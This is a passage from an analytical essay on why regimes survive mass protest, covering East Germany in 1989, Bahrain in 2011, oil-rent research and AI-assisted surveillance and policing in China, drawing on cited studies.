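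Soviet troops saved East Germany's ruling party, the SED, during the 1953 uprising. They had no ties to the protesters, but the SED did not control them. The party spent the next 36 years building up its network of informers. By 1989, however, Gorbachev had made it clear that he would not use force to keep allied governments in power, and the Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks.

After Moscow refused to help, East Germany could still have carried out a massacre with its own army. Honecker kept most of it in the background on 9 October. If he had sent it in and the soldiers had refused to shoot, or the shooting had drawn even larger crowds, no one would have rescued him.

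The Chinese leadership had no foreign protector either, and it still put down a much larger movement. It declared martial law in Beijing in May 1989, but crowds surrounded the first troops and stopped them from reaching the centre. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The leadership removed and later imprisoned him, and sent his army in under other officers, along with units from several other regions. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people.

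East Germans had China's crackdown on protesters in mind when they marched. In *Unwahrscheinliches Glück*, Maubach describes a leaflet from East Berlin that warned that "China is not far away". The fear was reasonable, because the East German parliament had publicly supported the crackdown.

Xu's refusal might have started a cascade, but Deng Xiaoping had decided to use force and had many other units to choose from. Chinese leaders also had two weeks between their first failure and the massacre to find obedient troops, while Leipzig's police chief had a few minutes. More soldiers probably defied orders in Beijing than in Leipzig, so the number of refusals alone can't explain why one government survived and the other did not. A leadership determined to shoot can withstand some defection, while an undecided one may give way before anyone openly disobeys.

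### Does spying on people reduce protest?

Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations held in Leipzig in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. Marching was risky, so a large turnout showed that many people disliked the government enough to accept the risk. Others then changed their view of the regime and of their neighbours, and some joined in. On this theory, a crowd has the most effect when it is larger than people expected. Once the marches had made the regime's unpopularity obvious, further marches revealed less, and turnout slowly declined.

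This helps explain why the Stasi's knowledge was of so little use to the party. The Stasi had already collected much of the information about public discontent that the marches revealed, but had kept it secret. Once the marches made it public, informers couldn't make it secret again. However, Lohmann's study covers only one city under one regime, and it doesn't measure whether spying had kept earlier protests small.

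For that we need to compare places with different amounts of surveillance. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2024) corrects a 2021 study of communist Poland by the same researchers. They counted secret police officers in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, and compared the numbers with 276 protests by Solidarity, the independent trade union, between 1980 and 1986. They also measured sabotage by how little people produced on the "voluntary" Saturdays when the state expected them to work unpaid.

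Municipalities with more officers had more protests and less sabotage. But police may go where they expect trouble. To account for this, Hager and Krakowski used the locations of priests whom the secret police had turned into informers in the 1950s. These priests helped to recruit other informers, so their parishes later had more surveillance. The Catholic Church had chosen where to send the priests and had no wish to help the police, so their locations should have had little to do with how rebellious a place was.

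The original results suggested that surveillance provoked protest, but the researchers had left their control variables out of one stage of the calculation. The correction, which includes the controls in both stages, lowers the estimated effect of one more officer on protest from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much municipalities typically differ). The margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so the true effect could be a modest increase, nothing or a slight decrease. The reduction in sabotage held up, at 0.17 standard deviations per officer.

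Interviews and memoirs from the same study show how spying could backfire. Some people were angry at being watched. Others had to prove that they were not informers. Kazimierz Świtoń's opposition group, for example, accepted him only after he had joined a public hunger strike. Hager and Krakowski attribute the fall in sabotage to the discipline of Solidarity, which did not want to give the government an excuse for violence. But their sabotage figures end in 1979, a year before Solidarity existed, so fear of being caught seems at least as likely an explanation.

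Informers also did damage that outlasted the regime. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter et al., 2021) compares East German counties after reunification. Between 1980 and 1988, the share of people working as active informers ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent across counties. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where the opposition was stronger. But each of its district offices set its own strategy, so neighbouring counties in different districts could have very different numbers of informers for reasons that had little to do with the counties themselves.

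The researchers used these differences to estimate how informers affected people's later lives. In the 2019 version, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of informers, which is more than a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in heavily watched counties also took less interest in politics. These results cover the years after 1989, so we can't infer from them how many people the informers had deterred from protesting before then. But they suggest that a state loses trust and economic output when it recruits people to spy on their friends. Cameras and software might avoid some of that loss, because they don't give people a reason to suspect their friends.

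### What better surveillance could have changed

More information about the opposition groups would have made little difference. The Stasi had informers in all of them, and the leadership chose not to lock up the people it knew about. The 2,500 activists made up less than 4% of the crowd on 9 October. The rest did not need an organiser, because everyone in Leipzig knew where and when the Monday prayers ended. Lohmann notes a similar pattern in Italy and West Germany, where total protests and unorganised protests peaked at the same time.

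The Stasi knew much less about which ordinary people would march, and automated surveillance might have helped it find out. If cameras had identified most of the 20,000 people who marched on 2 October, the Stasi could have threatened each of them with the loss of a job or a university place before the next Monday. Some would have stayed at home, and their absence might have kept others away. But the threats might have made people angrier, and anyone who heard of 20,000 warnings would have learned how many others had marched.

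Once the march had begun, better information would have been of little use to the government. The Interior Ministry already had live pictures, which helped persuade its staff that the police could not clear the road.

The most useful thing for the party to learn might have been which militiamen would stay at home and which policemen would refuse to shoot. It could then have put together a smaller force that would obey. But it would still have needed a leader willing to order that force to shoot, and without Soviet help, a single mistake about the men's loyalty could have brought down the regime.

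## Bahrain in 2011: oil revenue and foreign police

Once the Soviet Union would no longer protect them, East Germany's leaders had to rely on police and militiamen who lived among the protesters. In February 2011 the king of Bahrain faced a revolt that was larger relative to the population, but many of his police came from abroad and a neighbouring monarchy was willing to send troops.

The king also needed little tax from his subjects. Bahrain, a group of islands off the Saudi coast, had about 1.2 million inhabitants, slightly under half of them citizens. It had no personal income tax, and oil supplied more than four-fifths of government revenue. Most of the crude came from Abu Safah, an offshore field that Saudi Arabia operates and shares with Bahrain, so the king's ability to rule while collecting little tax depended partly on the Saudi government.

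### Whom the king recruited

The ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni Muslim, while most citizens are Shia. Barany (2011) writes in *The Role of the Military* that Bahrain has no conscription because its elites do not want Shia men to carry weapons or receive military training. ADHRB (2017), a group that campaigns for democracy in Bahrain, traces the recruitment of foreigners to British rule, when the Levy Corps began with about 100 Baluchi men from Oman. It says nearly every security body is now almost exclusively Sunni and increasingly foreign.

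The number of foreigners is harder to establish. The Middle East Institute in Singapore (2018) describes foreign mercenaries as the rank and file of the police, army and other security forces, whereas Barany mentions only officers and sergeants hired to fill gaps in the army. IHRC, an advocacy group, says most of the National Guard's roughly 2,000 members were not Bahraini.

Recruitment continued during the protests. The Bahrain Center for Human Rights found advertisements in Pakistani newspapers for former soldiers, including anti-riot instructors. In July, Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown* (2011) reported that Pakistani recruits had enlarged the National Guard and riot police by up to half. Most of these figures come from the government's critics, so the exact foreign share of the forces is less certain than their Sunni dominance.

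Time reported that the government offered its foreign recruits a fast route to citizenship. Like medieval slave soldiers, they had few relatives in the crowds they policed.

### From the first march to the state of emergency

*Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley et al., 2011) is the fullest account. It documents torture and unlawful killings by the king's forces, even though the king appointed the five foreign jurists who wrote it.

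On 12 February, two days before planned protests, the king granted every Bahraini family 1,000 dinars, or about $2,650. More than 6,000 people still protested on the 14th. Police killed a man that evening and another at his funeral the next day. Mourners then occupied the Pearl Roundabout, a large junction in the capital, Manama, and the king let them stay. By 11 p.m. on 16 February, more than 12,000 people were there.

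The police waited until about three in the morning, when only 1,500 or so people remained in the tents. More than 1,000 officers cleared the roundabout in half an hour. Police killed four people in and around it that morning. The Interior Ministry said its officers had fired in self-defence, but a human rights report, Refworld's *Events of 2011*, describes an attack on peaceful demonstrators, many of them asleep.

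The government had retaken the roundabout without foreign troops, but two days later Crown Prince Salman, who wanted negotiations, arranged for the army to withdraw, and the crowds returned. On 22 February, more than 150,000 people gathered there, according to estimates that Bassiouni and colleagues cite. That was about one in eight of the country's inhabitants, a share that would have been two million people in East Germany.

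The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that no government between 1900 and 2006 withstood a campaign that drew 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. Chenoweth later named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011.

The protests won concessions. The king pardoned 308 people and replaced four unpopular ministers. On 13 March the crown prince publicly accepted "a parliament with full authority" as a principle for talks. Al Wefaq, the largest opposition party, held out for an elected assembly that would write a new constitution. Bassiouni and colleagues think the party expected the growing protests to win more. Its leaders also believed that the government had broken its 2001 promises of reform. The crown prince faced a commitment problem, because he could not show that his family would honour a deal once the protests ended.

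By then protesters had blocked the main highway into the financial district, and Sunni and Shia groups were fighting in several towns. That night the king decided to ask the other Gulf monarchies for troops. Barany puts the force at about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates. The force guarded oil fields and other important sites, and Bassiouni and colleagues found that it took no part in riot control.

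The king declared a state of emergency on 15 March. At 5.30 the next morning the government sent in more than 5,000 of its own personnel, mainly police, supported by the army and National Guard. They retook the roundabout in a little over two hours, then cleared the financial district and the main hospital. The authorities later demolished the roundabout.

Bassiouni and colleagues link 35 deaths to the unrest between 14 February and 15 April. They attribute 13 civilian deaths to the security forces and five more to torture. The commission could not identify who killed another eight civilians. The remaining dead were four foreign workers, four police officers and a soldier. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, says the commission documented 1,500 arbitrary arrests.

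The government and private firms also punished people through their jobs. An estimated 80 to 85 per cent of employees went on strike on 20 February. That seems too high for the whole workforce, which was mostly foreign, but the strike was clearly large. Employers later fired workers en masse, according to the Bahrain Center for Human Rights' *Cosmetic Reforms* (2023), and universities expelled hundreds of students. With oil revenue and a large supply of foreign workers, the government could do without some of its citizens' labour.

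### Why the police kept obeying

A few police officers in uniform joined the protesters on 22 February, and some marched again three days later. Bassiouni and colleagues do not give a total, but there is no record of a whole unit changing sides.

Foreign recruitment is only one possible reason. Sunni Bahrainis in the security forces also had cause to fear a revolution led mostly by Shia. On 21 February a rally supporting the monarchy drew about 100,000 people by most estimates, so the king had a substantial minority of the population behind him. A ruler whom everyone opposed would have needed many more foreigners. The heads of the army, the Interior Ministry and the intelligence agency also all belonged to the Al Khalifa family and could hardly expect to keep their posts if the monarchy fell.

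The Saudi troops probably helped more by strengthening the leadership's resolve than by adding numbers. Bahraini police had cleared the roundabout on their own in February, but the king now knew he would not face a failed crackdown alone, as Honecker would have in 1989. The troops also freed Bahraini units from guard duty, which helped because there had sometimes been too few police. On 18 February, demonstrators had forced them to abandon a barricade.

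Foreign recruitment also created a grievance. Protesters demanded that the government revoke citizenship it had granted for political purposes. Ibrahim Sharif, an opposition politician quoted in Time, estimated that the government had offered citizenship to 60,000 foreign Sunnis in a decade. If all of them accepted, they would make up about a tenth of the citizen population.

Some of the leverage that Bahrainis lost went to Saudi Arabia rather than to their king. In 2018, when lower oil prices had left Bahrain deep in debt, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised it $10 billion. A Bahraini king who defied Saudi Arabia would risk losing his protector, his lender and much of his oil income.

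### Tunisia and Egypt

Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, fled on 14 January 2011, a month before Bahrain's protests began. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned on 11 February. Both had large police forces and conscript armies drawn from the same population as the protesters.

According to Barany, Ben Ali told his army chief, Rachid Ammar, to send troops to help the police, but Ammar refused and put his soldiers between the police and the crowds. Later researchers have questioned whether the army defected in this way. There is less doubt that the army had little reason to save Ben Ali, who had kept it small, poorly funded and out of politics while favouring the police.

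Egypt's army was much more privileged. It ran farms and factories and received $1.3 billion a year from the United States. Its generals waited for more than two weeks, while some units detained protesters. The generals then took control of the country and persuaded Mubarak to go. Barany thinks many soldiers would have refused to shoot. He also thinks the generals disliked Mubarak's son and likely successor, resented the growing police force and feared more violence would damage the army.

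Conscription did not prevent killing, however. Egypt's riot police were also largely conscripts, and an official inquiry counted at least 846 deaths in the uprising. In August 2013, after the army overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, Egyptian security forces killed hundreds more protesters. A soldier who shares a background with protesters may be reluctant to shoot them, but his commanders' interests matter too.

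Bellin argued in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) that autocracies last when their security forces have both the means and the will to repress. Money and foreign support help. It also helps if the security forces are built on personal ties, because officers who owe their careers to the ruler's family have more to lose if it falls. Large protests make repression less likely because they make using force riskier. After the Arab uprisings, Bellin concluded in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) that the will to repress was still pivotal.

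Bahrain fits this theory well, since its oil money, Saudi support and royal relatives in command outweighed an enormous protest. But the theory is harder to apply in advance. Egypt's army also had money and foreign support, and nobody could measure its will to repress until Mubarak needed it. The Doha Institute's *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* ranks the army's own character first among the influences on generals and the foreign environment last. That ranking may be right for generals, but in Bahrain foreign help also affected what the king dared to order.

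Syria shows that conscripts can serve a ruler for years if loyal officers command them. Officers from President Bashar al-Assad's Alawite minority dominated the army, which used tanks against largely unarmed protesters in 2011. Assad stayed in power with help from Iran and Russia until December 2024, when his allies did not rescue him and his army collapsed within two weeks.

Armed machines might have let Mubarak's police hold the streets, but if his generals had commanded the machines, they could still have removed him.

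### Does oil help autocracies last?

Good Authority's *Why the modest harvest of the Arab Spring* argues that whether an Arab regime survived the 2011 uprisings depended on the repressive capacity and the income from oil or similar sources that it already had, and that foreign intervention explains exceptions such as Libya. A handful of countries in one region can't establish this, but political scientists have tested a broader version of the claim, which they call the political resource curse.

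Michael Ross gave the argument its best-known test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to see whether countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later. He controlled for income, religion and how democratic each country had been before. Countries that exported more oil were less democratic, and this was also true outside the Middle East.

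Ross suggested that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. He also suggested that it pays for security forces, and that oil can make a country rich without moving people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise. He found only tentative support for each explanation.

Oil producers may also have been autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and compared producers with resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that resources had made countries slightly more democratic.

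Saudi Arabia shows how the two methods can give different results. In a worldwide comparison, it is a rich oil exporter with very little democracy, which supports Ross. But it was already an absolute monarchy before it found oil, and neighbouring Jordan, which has almost no oil, is also a monarchy. Comparing Saudi Arabia with its own past and its own region therefore gives much less evidence of an oil curse.

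Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had averaged across two very different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and took much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected far more of the money. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data, allowing oil's effect to differ before and after this change, and found that oil had hindered democracy only afterwards.

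This plausibly explains the earlier disagreement but does not settle it. Oil prices soared in the same decade, so it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of wealth. Many countries in Latin America, Asia and Eastern Europe also became democratic after the 1970s, and oil states stand out partly because they did not. Whether we think Saudi Arabia would have become democratic without oil depends on whether we think it would have resembled South Korea or Jordan.

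Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) studies oil discoveries, which depend more on geology and less on government policy than oil exports do. He estimates that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. Governments still influence where companies explore, but Tsui's estimate and Andersen and Ross's result together make it more likely than not that oil has helped autocracies in recent decades.

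Oil wealth may have helped rulers mainly against other elites. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each dictatorship with itself over time. More oil wealth reduced the risk that a rival autocratic group would take over, but they found no clear effect on the chance of democracy. Oil wealth was also associated with higher military spending, which may have kept officers content. On this evidence, the apparent loss of popular leverage partly reflects rulers' greater security against coups.

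### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could affect states much as oil revenue does. They say governments and companies invest in people largely because they get their income from people's work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, the income will come from data centres and software instead. Those in power will then have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, and workers will have little to bargain with. To avoid this, Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions, reduce the dangers of AI without concentrating control over it, and spread AI tools that make individuals more productive.

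The comparison depends first on who receives the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthened autocrats only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Private firms own most of today's leading AI systems, and a few countries host nearly all of them. A government that can tax or seize such a firm might resemble Saudi Arabia. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to foreign software would lose wage taxes and gain very little, which would weaken it.

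Oil states also still depend on workers. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The strike helped bring down the shah, although he had oil money and a large army. The workers were a small part of the labour force, but most of the government's revenue depended on their work. Engineers at a data centre could have similar power as long as it can't run without them.

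Bahrain's king used oil money to hire foreign police, but he still had to find people who would obey him. Iran's rulers have also used foreign militias against protesters. Capable enough machines could do the policing as well as earn the money, so AI could make a ruler less dependent on his people than oil ever has. It could also make emigrating harder. A Bahraini who loses his job can look for work in a country that needs workers, but that would be little help if AI had replaced workers everywhere.

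On the other hand, many oil monarchies spend heavily on citizens whose taxes they do not need. In February and March 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits, along with 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry. Fear of revolt was an obvious motive, and automated police might weaken that fear. But rulers may also want loyal supporters, international prestige or the approval of their own relatives, and those with few citizens and plenty of oil can easily afford to be generous. Such spending is still not guaranteed. Equatorial Guinea's government grew rich on oil from the 1990s but spent little of the money on schools and clinics.

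Norway has been generous for a different reason. It was a well-established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its voters could remove a government that kept the money for itself. Most of the evidence for a resource curse concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic, so it is less useful for predicting what AI income would do to a country like Norway. But Norwegian voters have also been workers, taxpayers and soldiers throughout the oil years, and Drago and Laine worry about a world in which voters are no longer needed in any of these roles.

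## Facial recognition and police in China

China's Communist Party recruits its police from the population they watch, unlike Bahrain's king, who hired foreigners to police people he did not trust. The Party has given its police the largest AI surveillance system in the world. Nearly all of this technology is used for preventive repression, and people still make the arrests and use the force.

### What the police buy after a protest

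*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the most careful measurement of the effects of facial recognition. It compares Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports around the world. It gave them 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott something.

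To measure purchases, the researchers matched the sellers in 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from these firms. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

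A booming city might have more protests and also more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue. They used the weather as a further test, because it affects whether people gather but does not itself give police a reason to buy software. Weather matters most when people are already restless, so the researchers combined 18 measurements of local weather with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

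Unrest that arose in this way also led to more purchases. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but it depends partly on how the procedure randomly divides the data. Across 100 such divisions, the middle estimate was 0.24, close to the original 0.2.

### How much unrest it prevents

Beraja and colleagues found that weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI. They used weather because the police buy the software where they have had trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it would not show whether it works. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had bought more cameras as well, the reduction was half or slightly more. Extra cameras without the AI made no clear difference, perhaps because nobody had time to watch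 all the footage.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that well-run prefectures simply buy more software and have fewer protests.

The figure of a quarter applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather. In average weather, the AI made almost no difference. The margin of error is also wide, and with all the controls included, the results are compatible with a reduction of about 2 to 54 per cent. The results still fit Dragu and Lupu's prediction that better technology helps governments stop more opposition before it can organise.

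The study also contains some evidence that machines have replaced police. A year after a police department bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and a larger share of them worked at desks instead of on patrol. The fall in hiring was statistically significant but may have been small, and the average prefecture hired only about 59 officers a year. Departments may also have hired fewer officers because they had spent the money on software.

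Still, the shift to desk jobs affects what the police can do. An officer at a screen can trace a protester through the city but can't block a road. A department that hires fewer patrol officers may get better at preventing protests but rely more on the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, when prevention fails.

The findings about unrest depend on news reports. If police who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest will appear to fall even if only the reporting has fallen. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left news of local unrest alone and that counts from Radio Free Asia show similar levels of unrest. The pattern also holds separately for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive officials consider them. Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result, though all of these counts miss protests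 that nobody reported.

Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, though they add "yet" in brackets.

They do think that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. After a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency. A government that spends on security because it fears protest can thus help fund software that other governments buy.

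### The people behind the cameras

Minxin Pei, who thinks informants matter more than cameras, presents his evidence in *The Sentinel State* (2024). He gathered it from yearbooks and police histories that local governments publish, which sometimes inadvertently reveal sensitive details. The table gives his national estimates, from China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) and his essay *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei 2024).

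| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Uniformed police | about 2 million |
| Political police | 60,000 to 100,000 |
| General informants, mostly unpaid | 9.8 to 15.4 million |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million |

China has one political police officer for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, while East Germany's Stasi had one employee for every 165 to 180. But informants make up a similar share of the population in both countries, around 1 per cent. The Communist Party manages with so few specialists because it spreads the work among ordinary police stations, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) describes another part of the system, grid management, in which the government divides towns into units of about 1,000 people and assigns an attendant to patrol each one and report problems through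 an app. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants.

Human watchers are useful partly because they are hard to avoid. People can hide from a camera with a mask and block a phone's signal with foil, but they can't be sure which colleague is reporting to the police. Officials also check on people on the watch lists in person. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, they may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists this closely would take 36 to 63 million people, so officials can do it only for a few. Cameras and phone tracking make it cheaper to monitor the rest.

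Only about 3 per cent of what the general informants report concerns people the party regards as enemies, such as dissidents or members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The rest is about local grievances and what people are saying. A language model could gather much of this from complaints and online messages. In 2008, informants in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, warned the police that schoolteachers were trying to organise a strike over the internet. Software that reads group chats could have detected the plan too, but it could not have joined an underground church and won the trust of its members, as some police spies do.

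Pei's numbers are rough, and some of the local figures behind them are old, including a 1993 count of one city's political police. He also says outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the government keeps it secret. So he has good evidence that surveillance in China takes an enormous amount of labour, but weaker evidence that the labour matters more than the software. He has no test of informants' effect comparable to the weather test for facial recognition. Even if the system depends mainly on people, facial recognition could still prevent some protests, as Beraja and colleagues found.

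Pei also doesn't think that technology saves money. Cameras in dusty cities need constant cleaning, networks break down, and the local governments that pay about 85 per cent of domestic security costs are short of funds. He thinks the system copes because it watches slightly under 1 per cent of the population and most other people are fairly content. If a slump turned another 1 per cent into potential opponents, it might not cope. That is an informed guess. Automation would be especially valuable to the party in such a slump, because software can follow twice as many phones without twice as many staff.

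Pei also doubts that other autocrats can copy China by buying its equipment, since they can't import a party with members in every neighbourhood. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) draw a more worrying conclusion in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They think AI may add more to a government that is only starting to become authoritarian than to an established police state, because such a government can now buy a ready-made system that would once have taken decades to build.

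### What the software does in 2026

Weber expects the Chinese system to need far fewer people. It now has about 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. With DeepSeek's language models, police can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie, for example. Models can also suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs, which command-centre staff used to decide. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a system for running cities that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, starting in Yichang and Wuyishan. Officials still set its goals and approve the most important decisions.

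Weber imagines that after a protest, such a system could identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport for two days and keep their cars within a certain area. Officials would step in only if something unusual happened. The example is hypothetical, but China did use software to restrict people's movements during the pandemic.

On the street, machines mostly help officers. Weber quotes a police maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders". *AI-empowered safety* (Ji 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes a squad of robots in the city of Wuxi. Some tell riders to wear helmets, and others answer questions about residence registration. Robot dogs work alongside officers and enter dangerous places for them. The police plan to let robots patrol housing estates alone, but the robots would report any incident to a command centre, where officers could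 direct the response. The article is publicity, so it is unlikely to understate what the robots can do.

Other companies and institutes hope to sell predictive systems. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts police as an incident begins and reviews footage of any incident it missed in order to improve. Zhang's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 promoted cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Patents and sales pitches are poor evidence that a product works. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how courts and prisons also use AI.

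Online censorship is probably where machines have replaced the most people. Older filters looked for banned words, so users wrote "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonise", a euphemism for censorship. They also posted text as upside-down pictures. Internet companies employed thousands of moderators to catch such tricks. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, newer models can detect sarcasm and read upside-down pictures, so companies no longer need large numbers of moderators. People now supervise the systems and decide the most difficult political cases.

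A moderator who sympathised with a post could once have let it through, and this small form of defection becomes rarer as software takes over moderation. But moderators had much less leverage than soldiers, because a company could easily replace them. The Insider, Weber and Ji do not report how many moderators or officers have lost their jobs to AI.

Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, describe AI in Chinese policing as "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that does the work is still fragmented. AI platforms are meant to let the central leadership see more without reorganising that bureaucracy. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this may create new vulnerabilities.

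The party has long tolerated complaints about local officials because they direct anger away from Beijing. Weber suggests that if people believe the leadership can see everything, they may blame it for whatever goes wrong in their town.

Protests have continued despite this technology. Carrozza and colleagues report that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks public protest, has recorded a rising number of incidents. Many protests in China are about unpaid wages, seized land or demolished homes, which surveillance can't resolve. The rising count suggests that the party has not come close to stopping people from acting together, although there might have been even more protests without surveillance.

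### Health codes and blank paper

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between flagging too many harmless people and missing real opponents "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that China swings between the two errors, tightening its controls at sensitive moments and loosening them abruptly when people react.

The main example is the health code, a pandemic scheme that gave each person a colour. People with green codes could travel and enter public places, while those with red codes could be confined to their homes. Some people received red codes by mistake, with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Depositors protested anyway that July, and the demonstration ended in violence.

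In October a protester hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing that called for elections, an end to lockdowns and the removal of Xi. On 24 November a fire in a high-rise building killed ten people in Ürümqi, in the far west, and many blamed the lockdown there. Thousands of people then protested in Shanghai and other cities. The protests became known as the White Paper protests because some people held up blank sheets of paper.

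Pei told Cheung that the authorities lost time because it was a Saturday. Many officials were off duty, and those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He thinks a government that doesn't crack down within 24 hours can expect copycat protests. On 7 December the government lifted many of its restrictions, and the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

So people living under the world's largest surveillance system still had some leverage over the government, although it changed only a policy and kept all its power. It is hard to say how much leverage they had, because the restrictions were already straining the economy and local administration, and the government might have dropped them soon anyway.

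The episode is a weaker example of the calibration dilemma. The officials in Henan knew exactly whom they wanted to stop and did not misjudge who was dangerous. People in November were angry about the lockdown itself, and would probably have hated it just as much if the government had enforced it with paper passes. The more important lesson of the health code may be that a government can confine selected people within minutes, although it still needs guards and shop staff to check the colours at the door.

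Weber's example from 2024 is more about prediction. Tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings. They had no political aim and made no secret of the rides. The authorities had been watching for weeks but did not foresee how quickly the fashion would spread, and they stopped the rides only after cyclists had clogged the highway.

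### If a second check costs almost nothing

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will not solve the calibration dilemma. In their example of a million people and ten real threats, a test that is 99 per cent accurate leaves officers with about 10,000 false alarms to check by hand. Checking them takes so long that the system loses the speed that made it attractive. This is correct for a single test, but the size of the problem depends on how much time and effort a follow-up test takes.

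If China scanned all 1.4 billion people every month, the system would produce about 14 million alerts each time. Spending an hour on each alert would take some 93,000 full-time officers, about as many as the entire political police on Pei's higher estimate. If a language model could instead go through each flagged person's messages, journeys and purchases for ten cents, the monthly bill would be $1.4 million, which is trivial for a large state.

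If each new check is also 99 per cent accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to earlier ones, the list shrinks very quickly.

| Number of checks | Real threats still on the list | Harmless people still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

Each check multiplies by 99 the odds that a person on the list is a real threat. The odds start at about one to 100,000, and after three checks they are nearly ten to one in favour. The extra checks also cause little resentment, because people resent it when the police question them or confine them to their homes, but won't notice a computer checking their file again.

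But the mistakes would probably be related. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 harmless people look just like opponents in every record the state holds. One might turn off her phone every Sunday because she is having an affair, and another might read banned news but never dream of protesting. A model that rereads the same records would keep misjudging them. The list would stay at about 510 people, with about 50 harmless people for every real threat. To shorten it further, the state would need new information, and it might have to send an officer or an informant to get it.

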